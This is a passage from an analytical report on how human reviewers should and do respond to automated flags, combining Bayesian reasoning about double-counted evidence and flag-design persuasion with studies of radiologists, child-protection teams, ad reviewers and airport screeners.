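The strictest setting is best for a system that decides alone, but a reviewer does better with the middle setting because they can clear many of the extra false alarms and keep the extra frauds. Wickens and Colcombe cite another result from Sorkin and Woods, that the person and system together may outperform the person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. A rational reviewer with unlimited time would never do worse with an extra signal, so this limit presumably comes from the work that false alarms create.

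Even when a reviewer and a system combine their judgments ideally, the gain is modest. Meyer and Kuchar measure ability as the gap, in standard deviations, between the average impressions that bad and sound cases make. If the reviewer and the system each have a gap of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. A system with a gap of 0.5 raises the same reviewer only to 1.08, and a system with a gap of 2 reaches only 2.06 with the reviewer's help.

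The theory also leaves out the option many reviewers have of seeking more information before they decide. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, describe air traffic controllers who receive an alert and delay acting until they know more. A benefits official can ask for another document. It is rational to search flagged files harder, because further evidence is worth most when it could change the decision, and it usually takes much less evidence to change the decision on a flagged file than on an unflagged one.

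### Evidence counted twice

These calculations assume that the reviewer's evidence is independent of the flag, given whether the file is fraudulent. Flagged files must look no worse to the reviewer than unflagged ones, both among fraudulent files and among honest ones. Meyer and Kuchar also make this assumption, but they warn that a person and an aid often receive correlated information.

A system might flag a request whenever the name on the bank account differs from the claimant's name. If this happens in 80% of fraudulent requests and 5% of honest ones, the error rates are the same as before. The reviewer opens a flagged file and notices the mismatch. If they multiply the odds by 16 for the flag and again for the mismatch, they get a 72% probability of fraud. The true figure is still 13.9%, because the flag and the mismatch are the same fact. A reviewer who made this mistake every time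 would refuse all 575 flagged requests, 495 of them from honest people.

To avoid it, the reviewer has to ask what the evidence adds once they know about the flag:

odds after the flag and the evidence = (1 ÷ 99) × 16 × (chance of the evidence in bad flagged cases ÷ chance of the evidence in sound flagged cases)

Every flagged case in this example has a mismatch, so the last factor is 1 and the mismatch adds no evidence beyond the flag. Reviewers can make the same error with unflagged requests. A reviewer who sees matching names and treats the lack of a flag as separate reassurance will expect about 4 frauds among the 9,425 unflagged requests, when there are 20.

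How much a flag should count after the reviewer has read the file depends on what triggered it. If the trigger was a mismatch in surnames and the claimant produces a marriage certificate that explains it, the flag should count for nearly nothing. Other flags depend on information that the reviewer can't see. A system might detect that ten claimants gave the same bank account, while the reviewer has only one claimant's file. Finding nothing wrong in that file is weak evidence of honesty, because the suspicious pattern was never in it. A reviewer who doesn't know the reason for a flag can't tell whether the file contains the evidence behind it. They may count that evidence twice if it does, or dismiss the flag too readily if it doesn't.

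When problems are rare, a reviewer who wrongly treats a flag as independent evidence can greatly overestimate the chance of a problem. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly suspect 1% of healthy people. If one of them suspects the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both suspect it and their evidence is independent, the probability is 83.1%. But if both are reacting to the same shadow on an X-ray, the second opinion adds no information, so the probability is still 6.5%.

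Real overlap is usually partial. Amin and colleagues define an overlap coefficient, the share of the system's information that the person already has. In their model the person estimates a quantity, and the system offers a graded recommendation rather than a flag. A person who wrongly treats the recommendation as independent still benefits from it if the overlap is below one half. Above one half, the recommendation helps only if

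precision of the system > (2 × overlap − 1) × (precision of prior knowledge + precision of the person's own information)

where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Say that the person's prior knowledge and own information each have a precision of 1, the system has a precision of 0.5, and the overlap is three quarters. The person's average squared error is 0.50 without the system. It would fall to 0.49 if they used the recommendation correctly, but it rises to 0.52 if they count the shared information twice. Here an informative system makes its user worse.

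Greater accuracy can eventually outweigh this penalty, but it does not by itself reduce the overlap. Amin and colleagues show that the coefficient stays about the same if a system improves by using more data from the same sources. They suggest instead training systems to predict what people miss.

Giving a system too little weight is safer than giving it too much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, prove that people whose only mistake is to underweight an AI's predictions still make better decisions with them than without them, whereas people who ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own can do worse. The radiologists in their experiment made both mistakes. Meyer and Kuchar find a similar asymmetry for weak aids, where people who trust the aid too little only lose its benefit, while those who trust it too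 much can perform worse than they would alone.

### Steering a rational reviewer

So far the designer has wanted accurate decisions. But a company that earns a fee for every refusal might want as many refusals as possible, correct or not. It can choose which cases to flag, though it can't make a rational reviewer misread a flag.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) studied how much this kind of choice can influence a decision. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works and what the prosecutor wants.

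We can treat the investigation as a flagging system and the judge as its reviewer. Out of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty and 700 are innocent.

| Cases the system flags | Number of flags | Share of flags that are guilty | Cases the reviewer acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0 |
| All the guilty | 300 | 100% | 300 |
| All the guilty and three sevenths of the innocent | 600 | 50% | 600 |
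| Everyone | 1,000 | 30% | 0 |

The third policy is the designer's best. The reviewer acts in 60% of cases even though they know that 70% of people are innocent. (At exactly 50% the reviewer is indifferent, and the model assumes that they then act. A designer who wanted to be sure could flag slightly fewer innocent people.)

The designer's flags don't reduce the number of mistakes the reviewer makes. Without flags, the reviewer acts on nobody and lets 300 guilty people go. With them, the reviewer catches all the guilty but also punishes 300 innocent people. A system that flagged only the guilty would have prevented all of these mistakes.

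The limit follows from a simple count. Call the lowest probability at which the reviewer acts the action threshold. In the cases the reviewer acts on, the share that are bad must be at least this high. These cases can't contain more bad cases than exist, so

share of cases acted on × action threshold ≤ base rate

and the largest share that a designer can achieve is

min(1, base rate ÷ action threshold)

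With a base rate of 30% and an action threshold of 50%, the designer can flag at most 60% of cases and still have a rational reviewer act on every flag. To reach that limit, the designer flags every bad case and adds sound ones until the share of flags that are right falls to the threshold. Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, extend this to problems with several possible actions and few available messages. They find that the best design again puts the probability exactly at the threshold, as long as some cases must still get the default treatment. With only two possible actions, a flag is all the designer needs, since Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a message that only recommends an action can achieve as much as any more elaborate report.

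A designer has much less influence over serious actions when the problem is rare. In the main example the base rate is 1%, so a reviewer who requires a 50% probability of fraud before refusing a request will refuse at most 2% of requests, whatever the flagging policy. The designer has more influence over minor actions, which reviewers will take at lower probabilities. If the same reviewer will ask for an extra document whenever there is at least a 2% chance of fraud, a designer could get them to ask half of all claimants. If they ask at 1%, they will ask everyone. A reviewer's caution about refusals therefore gives claimants little protection from delays and demands for paperwork.

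### When the reviewer knows more or less

The limit assumes that the flagging policy is fixed, that the reviewer knows it, and that the reviewer has no other evidence.

Software can satisfy the first condition fairly well because it applies the same rule to every case, but not if a manager can add flags by hand. Suppose the reviewer in the prosecutor example suspects that one file in ten gets a flag regardless of the rule. The reviewer would then expect 640 flags, only 47% of them right, and would stop acting on flags altogether. The designer could restore the 60% by flagging fewer innocent people under the official rule, but only if such interference is fairly rare. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses problems like this, where the person receiving a report can't tell whether it followed the announced procedure. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the designer can't gain more from any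 weaker form of commitment than from a fixed, known policy.

Other evidence usually reduces the designer's power. Suppose the reviewer can run an independent check that gives a worrying result for 80% of guilty people and 40% of innocent ones. Under the policy with 600 flags, the reviewer now acts only on the 360 flagged people with worrying results, and makes 180 mistakes instead of 300. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even slight further evidence is valuable to the judge here, because the judge is indifferent between the two decisions.

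But a designer who expects the check can adapt. Without any flags, a worrying result means only a 46% probability of guilt, so the reviewer would never act. If the system flags 900 people and leaves out only 100, all innocent, a worrying result for a flagged person means a 50% probability. The reviewer then acts in 480 cases and makes 300 mistakes, as many as without flags. The check has reduced the designer's best result from 60% to 48%, but a system that flags nearly everyone can still change many decisions here.

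The designer may also be unsure how strict the reviewers are. Suppose half of them act when the probability of guilt is at least 50%, and the other half require 60%. The policy with 600 flags persuades only the first half, so reviewers act in 30% of cases. If the designer instead flags only 200 innocent people along with the guilty, both halves are persuaded and reviewers act in 50% of cases. A designer who is unsure about the reviewers therefore does better by sending more accurate flags.

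The limit can fail completely if it is the reviewer who lacks information. A reviewer who believes that the system flags only one innocent person in ten will think that 81% of flags are right. If the system in fact flags everyone, this reviewer will act in every case. They can protect themselves by counting the flags, since

positive predictive value ≤ base rate ÷ share of cases flagged

A reviewer who knows that 30% of people are guilty and sees a flag on every file can work out that only 30% of the flags are right. In the main example, the system flags 5.75% of cases and the base rate is 1%, so at most 17.4% of its flags can be right, and 13.9% actually are. The reviewer can do this check without knowing the system's threshold, but needs a reliable base rate, which DWP lacks for advances.

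Below that ceiling, there may be no single correct response. Suppose two reviewers in the main example are unsure whether the system works as described or flags 5% of cases at random. One thinks these possibilities are equally likely, so a flag should raise their estimate of fraud to 7.9%. The other is 90% sure the system works, so a flag should raise theirs to 12.8%. Both estimates follow from Bayes' rule. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, make the general point that when people don't know how a system produces its messages, the rule gives no unique answer without further assumptions about what they believe. A researcher who wants to show that a reviewer followed flags too readily therefore has to establish what the reviewer knew about the system.

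Hiding the flags does not remove this problem. Suppose an office mixes 575 flagged files with 575 unflagged ones drawn at random, and reviewers know the proportions but not which files are which. About 7% of the mixture is fraudulent, so a rational reviewer should start every file at a 7% probability of fraud. They will require more evidence against the flagged claimants than if they could see the flags, and much less against the others. The odd gap in the bank statement would now be enough for a refusal in any file, though only 3% of unflagged files with such a gap are fraudulent. If the office sent only flagged files and the reviewers knew it, hiding the flags would make no difference, because every reviewer would start from 13.9%.

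## How reviewers judge the cases that are flagged

Reviewers who judge the same file more harshly when it is flagged may be reasoning consistently with Bayes' rule, depending on why their judgement changed.

### Learning, anchoring and fear of blame

In the earlier example, the flagged file with an odd gap in the bank statement had a 71% chance of being fraudulent. Without the system, the chance would be 13%. A reviewer who raises their estimate from 13% to 71% has learned from the flag. Reviewers also learn when a flag leads them to a fact in the file that they had overlooked.

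Anchoring, by contrast, means starting from an initial judgement based on outside information and adjusting it until one is satisfied (Branch, Santana and Hegdé, 2022, *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making*). The danger is that people stop adjusting too soon. Suppose a reviewer starts from "probably fraud" and then finds out that this particular flag was random. The right estimate is 13% again, but the reviewer may come down only to 40%.

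A reviewer may also refuse a request they think is probably honest, because dismissing a flag leaves a record. If the claimant turns out to be a fraudster, the reviewer has overruled a warning, whereas they can blame a wrongful refusal on the system. If letting a flagged fraud through seems three times as bad to the reviewer as refusing an honest claimant, they will refuse flagged requests at a 25% chance of fraud instead of the 50% they would otherwise have required, even though their estimate of that chance has not changed.

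The three processes can produce the same refusal, but they respond differently to changes that a researcher could make:

| Change to the review | Effect of the flag if reviewers learn from it | If they anchor on it | If they fear blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers hear that the flags are random | Disappears | Remains | Remains if their managers still trust the flags |
| The flag appears only after reviewers record their own view | Stays the same | Shrinks | Stays the same |
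| The office stops recording who dismissed a flag | Stays the same | Stays the same | Disappears |
| Reviewers give a private estimate of the probability | Changes the estimate | Changes the estimate | Does not change the estimate |

Researchers often call all of this automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) defines it as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. By that definition, following a wrong flag is not automation bias if the reviewer had no good evidence against it. Most experiments count every wrong flag that people follow, so their figures include these cases as well as automation bias.

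### A text message beside a mammogram

Software that looks for breast cancer usually draws a mark on the image. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites earlier work in which people told to ignore such marks still did better when the marks were right and worse when they were wrong. The marks seem to capture attention automatically, so Patterson and Kunar tested a system that leaves the image alone and shows a short message next to it.

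In four experiments, 152 non-experts from a university research panel searched mammograms for a simulated cancer. Each person judged 300 images, 30 of which contained one. The system flagged 20 of these 30 images and 90 of the 270 normal ones. Participants knew that it made mistakes, but not how many.

| Experiment | Participants | Message if the system suspected cancer | Message if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
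| 1 | 39 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | 39 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

In the four experiments combined, participants raised more false alarms when the message pointed to cancer and missed more cancers when it did not. The message strongly affected how willing they were to report a cancer, but made no significant overall difference to how well they could tell cancers from normal tissue.

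Patterson and Kunar call this over-reliance, but some of it was justified. A message pointing to cancer raised the probability of cancer from 10% to 18%, and without one the probability fell to 5%. A perfect reasoner would therefore have required four times as much evidence to report cancer on images without such a message. Because no group worked without the system, the experiments can't show whether participants adjusted their judgments more than they should have.

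We can learn more from the wording, because the system's error rates were the same in every experiment. The gap in misses was larger with "Cancer Present" than with "Cancer Likely", and larger when every image had a message than when only suspicious images did. This is probably because people who don't know how accurate a system is take confident wording as a clue to its accuracy. Fear of blame is an unlikely explanation, since the participants were earning course credit and had no patients. The wording was a poor clue here, as "Cancer Present" was wrong on 90 of the 110 images that carried it.

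Even so, participants in Experiment 1, where a confident message appeared only on suspicious images, missed the fewest cancers overall and raised no more false alarms than the others. (Experiment 2 is a puzzle. Its participants missed more cancers when the message said "Cancer Likely" than when there was no message, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why.)

### Wrong suggestions to radiologists

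In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, so they might be expected to resist a wrong flag better than students. They read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with AI software that marked suspicious regions. The software had missed 14 cancers and wrongly flagged 14 cancer-free cases, many more errors than the readers would meet in normal practice.

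| Cases | Median share judged correctly without AI | Median share judged correctly with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the software missed | 71% | 39% |
| Sound cases that it wrongly flagged | 21% | 39% |

These readers recalled fewer healthy women when the software wrongly flagged their images. The harm came from cancers the software missed, and readers also searched those images less actively. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example of a wrong flag that did no harm. The software put three marks on a normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on this image for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

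The order of the readings could also explain these results. All ten readers worked without AI first. If they had become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more cases without cancer, which is the pattern in both rows of the table. A group that read the set twice without AI would have helped to rule this out.

In another experiment, radiologists did follow wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the study, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, which colour the areas the AI focused on. The AI suggested a category on the standard scale for grading suspicion, so it did more than flag cases. The researchers secretly moved 30% of its suggestions by one category.

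| | Followed wrong advice seen before their own reading | Switched to wrong advice after a correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, all six radiologists | 36.1% | 33.9% |
| AI alone, two least experienced | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| AI alone, two most experienced | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| AI with heatmaps, all six | 17.8% | 17.2% |

Pesapane's team calls the switches in the last column anchoring, but they look more like trust in a source that was usually right. The radiologists had no reason to suspect that anyone had tampered with it. A radiologist who gives up a reading they have already made is also moving away from their own anchor. And if anchoring on the AI were the main problem, the radiologists should have done much worse when they saw its advice first, but they did only slightly worse. That comparison is rough, because some of those who saw the advice first would presumably have chosen the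 same wrong category unaided.

One experience group made 25 wrong decisions out of 60 and the other made 18 out of 60, but each group had only two people, so the difference means little on its own. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger experiment that points the same way, in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, every experience group rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25%, and very experienced ones 45%. The drop from 80% overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because right suggestions presumably raised that figure. The first ten suggestions were also always correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

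AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* adds that the inexperienced readers in this experiment were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that wrongly made a case look more suspicious, which is the error closest to a false flag. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant cases, while the accuracy of trainees who had completed a placement in breast imaging stayed about the same. A flag should change a novice's decisions more than an expert's, even if both lower their criterion by the same amount, because the novice has weaker evidence of their own to weigh against it.

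This could also explain why readers in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026) followed at least 70% of the AI's false alarms, unlike the breast screeners Taib and colleagues tested. Unaided, the readers scored only 68.9% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. With the AI they scored 90.0%, despite the false alarms they accepted.

People can also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. Many breast screening programmes have two readers assess each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from AI rather than a person. But the AI raised so many more false alarms than human first readers that final accuracy was still lower with AI, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%.

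### A risk score in child protection

Unlike the experiments described so far, the randomised trial in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) had consequences for real cases. It took place in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide, within minutes, which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The tool showed teams a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. It had no threshold and did not flag cases, and a low score could reassure a team as much as a high one could alarm it.

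The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. It randomly assigned whether the team could see a family's scores. Teams consulted the tool in at least 73% of the cases where they could. Grimon and Mills counted the children's later hospital visits, so they did not have to treat the reviewers' own decisions as correct.

Admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose scores the teams could see. (In the first version of the paper, Grimon and Mills reported 29%, based on children whose reports arrived in the trial's first year. The newer figure covers all the children.) A broader index of harm also fell, though the result was only just statistically significant. Yet the teams didn't investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Instead, they investigated more children who had come to harm and fewer who were in better health.

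Teams that saw the score did not investigate more high-scoring children, which they should have done if they were anchoring on it or protecting themselves from blame. The score summarised a family's history with the agency, and notes from the teams' discussions suggest that those who saw it paid more attention to what it left out, such as who lived in the home and what had changed since earlier reports. Seeing the score improved decisions, mostly in complicated cases. A flag singles out only the high end, so it might push decisions towards the tool's ranking more than the score did.

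In a second trial, decisions did move in the direction of the risk score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in which supervisors in Northampton County received a score. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and Baron and colleagues found no sign that racial disparities had grown. The fall in reports suggests that the change in decisions helped, but it is weaker evidence than hospital records, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that neighbours and teachers might report.

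Reviewers can also treat a 20-point score much like a flag, noticing it only when it is extreme. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range.

### Flags on video advertisements

Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied a system that only flags cases, at a company that generates video advertisements with AI. Several AI models, called judges, look for different kinds of faults, such as a mispronounced word or a product that doesn't match its catalogue photos. A human reviewer must accept or reject every finding.

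Reviewers rejected 153 of the pronunciation judge's 187 flags, or 82%. That rate seems about right, because only 28 of the judge's 90 flags were correct in a separate test on lines that people had labelled without seeing its output.

Reviewers accepted the product judge's findings much more often, at 75%. On 60 of the advertisements, reviewers who could see the findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two people who reviewed the same advertisements with the findings hidden marked 26% on average. One of them had also taken part in the original round, marking 57% of scenes with the findings visible and only 19% two weeks later without them.

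Whether the flags helped or misled these reviewers depends on how many scenes were really defective, and nobody had labelled those scenes independently. The judge's results on 120 other scenes give a rough idea. It flagged 26 of the 29 defective scenes and 30 of the 91 clean ones. In the main set of 120 advertisements, it flagged 70% of scenes.

| Assumption about the main set | Scenes that are defective | Product flags that are right |
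|---|---|---|
| The judge's error rates were the same as in the labelled set | About 65% | About 84% |
| Defects were as common as in the labelled set | 24% | At most 35% |

On the first assumption, reviewers without findings missed most of the defects, and those with findings were, if anything, a little too sceptical. On the second, reviewers accepted a large number of false flags. Agarwaal and colleagues think the main set probably contained more defects, but say they can't tell how much of the acceptance was due to over-trust. They suggest a crossover study with more reviewers, in which each person sees some advertisements with findings and some without.

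### When reviewers tell good flags from bad ones

Reviewers seem to do best when they can check a flag directly. Anyone can play a line of narration and hear whether the speaker says the brand name properly. Garbled text on a product is just as easy to check, and reviewers accepted 90% of the product judge's findings about it, compared with 61% of its findings about shape, colour, logos or markings. It is harder to decide whether a suitcase wheel is in exactly the right place, and a reviewer may have little evidence besides the flag.

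Having information that the system lacks also helps reviewers. The child protection model did not use the allegation in the new report, which the team had just heard read aloud. Before the trial, the social workers practised on examples where this mattered. A child with a long history might score high even though the new allegation did not legally amount to abuse or neglect, while a clear allegation of sexual abuse required an investigation even if the child had no history. The workers got no explanation of individual scores, but they knew what information the model lacked. Radiologists reading the same image as the AI have less of an advantage, and those in Milan did not know when its advice was likely to be wrong.

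The evidence on explanations is mixed. In Milan, heatmaps were associated with half as many wrong decisions, and the least experienced radiologists improved most. But the radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last session, on their third reading of the images, so practice may account for part of the gain. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians were right 61.7% of the time with a systematically biased AI and 63.9% when it also gave explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows which areas of an image the AI used but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's output,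 although the order made little difference in his own experiment.

Advertisement reviewers marked fewer scenes without findings, even when they spent more time. The median review took 4.1 minutes with findings and 2.9 minutes without. Agarwaal and colleagues found that in reviews without findings that lasted at least 4.1 minutes, reviewers still marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the same advertisements with findings. This suggests that the reviewers needed to know where to look, but it does not show what would happen if an office gave everyone more time, because people who chose to spend longer may have had harder advertisements.

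None of these studies varied the blame that a reviewer would face, so they don't show how large its effect is in a real office. In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch proposes reducing automation bias by making users feel accountable for their own decisions. This could backfire if the office holds people accountable for only one kind of decision. If officials must justify in writing each flag they dismiss, but not each flagged claimant they refuse, agreeing with the system is quicker and safer for them. The Colorado teams faced no penalty for not using the score.

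## What reviewers miss when nothing is flagged

Even a rational reviewer catches fewer of the problems that a system leaves unflagged, because the lack of a flag is evidence that a case is sound. Real reviewers may miss even more, either because they stop looking too early or because a flag on one part of a case keeps them from noticing a problem in another.

### How flags change a search

According to *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023), people searching an image look first at whatever stands out most. If that spot turns out to be harmless, they move to the next most prominent one. They keep searching until they find a target or reach a quitting threshold, the point at which they give up. A bright box around part of the image draws their attention first, whether or not it is right. A wrong box uses up some of their effort,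 so they may give up before they reach the real problem.

When there is no flag, people may give up sooner because they expect to find nothing. Experiments on rare targets support this. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did. In later work, people searching for rare targets moved their eyes less, failed to look at the target more often, and wanted more evidence before reporting one. A good flagging system makes problems rarer among the cases it leaves unflagged (0.21% instead of 1% in the main example), so it could have the same effect.

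It can be sensible for reviewers to search unflagged files less thoroughly. Suppose that an extra minute with a file uncovers 30% of the problems still hidden in it. If 1% of all files contain a hidden problem, spending an extra minute on each of 1,000 files will find three problems on average. If only 0.2% of unflagged files contain one, the same effort on those files will find about 0.6. A busy reviewer should therefore spend less time on each unflagged file, even though this means missing more of the few bad ones. Spending less time becomes a mistake if the system misses more problems than the reviewer thinks.

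### Where radiologists look

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eye movements of twelve breast screening radiologists from ten institutions. The radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI. The AI scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

| | Without AI | With AI |
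|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast that radiologists looked at closely | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the region with the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Reading time per examination | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Share of cancers detected | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Share of healthy women cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% |

Only the first two differences in the table are statistically significant. But overall accuracy also rose significantly, from 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The radiologists searched less of the breast and did better because the AI usually directed them to the right places, so a narrower search is not in itself a sign of harm.

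Radiologists also seem to have taken a low score as a sign that a mammogram was normal. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that low scores reassured them and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. The reassurance was justified on these images. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School points out that the AI alone was more accurate than the radiologists who used it, and that it could have cleared half of the normal mammograms without missing any of the cancers. He proposes using such systems so that radiologists don't have to read some cases at all. However, the study included only 75 cancers, and a system that misses 4% of cancers would still have about a one in twenty chance of catching all 75.

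The results were very different for cancers that the AI missed. The readers tested by Taib and colleagues found far fewer of these with AI than without it, but their eye movements changed much less. AuntMinnie reports that on these images the readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it, and that the fixations lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Such small changes seem unlikely to explain so many extra misses on their own. The readers may often have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

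Flags do not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes that imitated an AI, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. When a box correctly marked a lesion, they found it 1.3 seconds sooner than without the box, but took longer overall and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Because the reading with boxes always came first, the difference could also mean that they hurried through the second round.

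The experiment also included 24 lesions that the boxes failed to mark. Half were in images with no box, and half were in images with a box in the wrong place. The table shows how many each radiologist found. (The last two columns follow from the published totals.)

| | No box: found with the system | No box: found without it | Wrong box: found with the system | Wrong box: found without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
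| Radiologist 1 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Radiologist 2 | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Radiologist 3 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

Nearly all the harm came from one of the three, the radiologist who followed the boxes most closely, which an average would hide. Treating the lack of a box as an all-clear also helped that radiologist, who correctly cleared 47 of the 48 healthy images without a box, compared with 31 when reading without the system. On images without a box, they missed six more lesions but raised 16 fewer false alarms. The overall effect is harmful if missing a lesion does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a false alarm, but it would be more favorable in a clinic where lesions are rarer.

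### Flags in the wrong place

In the SNAP simulation, reviewers could miss errors in flagged files because the procedure did not include searching the rest of the file. Airport screeners have to search the whole bag, so a miscue can harm their work only by changing how they search or judge the bag.

Huegli and colleagues recruited 112 professional screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99, leaving out six with incomplete trials and seven with unusually low detection rates. Leaving out the weakest performers could hide some of the harm if miscues contributed to their poor results. After 66 practice images with feedback, each screener had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 534 X-ray images of bags. The images contained 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives, with at most one of these per bag.

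A simulated detector looked only for explosives. It flagged 48 of the 64 bombs (a 75% hit rate) and 32 of the other 470 bags (a false alarm rate of about 7%). Huegli and colleagues randomly divided the screeners into three groups, which differed only in where those 32 false alarms appeared.

| Group | Wrong flags on harmless bags | Wrong flags on bags with a gun | Wrong flags on bags with a knife |
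|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The screeners knew that all these errors were possible and knew the overall false alarm rate, but not how often each kind of error occurred.

Screeners who saw only false alarms detected more knives than the other two groups, with a difference of about 8 percentage points across the groups. The detector did not scan for knives, so its errors affected a part of the job in which it had no role. The pattern was weaker for guns, which are larger and easier to spot. The group that saw only miscues detected about as many guns as the group that saw only false alarms, but the group that saw both kinds of error detected significantly fewer.

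The 8-point drop in detection understates the effect on bags with miscues. In the group that saw only miscues, half of the knives were in bags with a wrong flag. If the whole loss occurred in those bags, detection there fell by about 16 points. In the group that saw both kinds of error, only a quarter of the knives were in such bags, but the overall loss was similar. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners who saw only miscues learned that a wrong flag meant there was a weapon elsewhere in the bag. Screeners who saw both kinds of error could not rely on this, and neither can screeners at a real airport, where nearly all wrong flags fall on harmless bags.

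Huegli and colleagues think miscues may lead screeners to stop searching. Response times did not differ significantly between groups, so they don't directly support this explanation, and the experiment did not track eye movements. Screeners may also have seen part of a knife but had less time left to recognise it. Weapons were much more common in the experiment than in real baggage, and Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm when weapons are rare.

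The results were more reassuring for bombs, of which the three groups detected 93%, 92% and 90%, with no significant difference. Even if screeners found every bomb that the detector flagged, they must also have found at least 60% to 72% of those it missed, depending on the group, so they clearly kept looking when nothing was flagged. But every group had the detector, so the experiment can't show whether they would have found more of these bombs without it.

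As a remedy, Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every flagged bag for a second search, where staff open it or test it for traces of explosives, while screeners continue to check all the images. A miscue would then help to catch the knife, because the wrong flag would still get the bag searched. However, the system would no longer be strictly flag-only, since its alarm alone would trigger a search.

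### How false alarms affect trust in silence

The students tested by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler relied less on a system's silence when its flags were often wrong. All 60 had to look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits, which appeared for two seconds each. In some blocks of the experiment, a red or green label first told the students whether to expect a target, and in others they had no help. This allowed the researchers to measure both kinds of trust against each student's unaided work:

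compliance = criterion without a label − criterion after a "target" label

reliance = criterion after a "no target" label − criterion without a label

If reliance is zero, the all-clear has made no difference to how much evidence the student needs.

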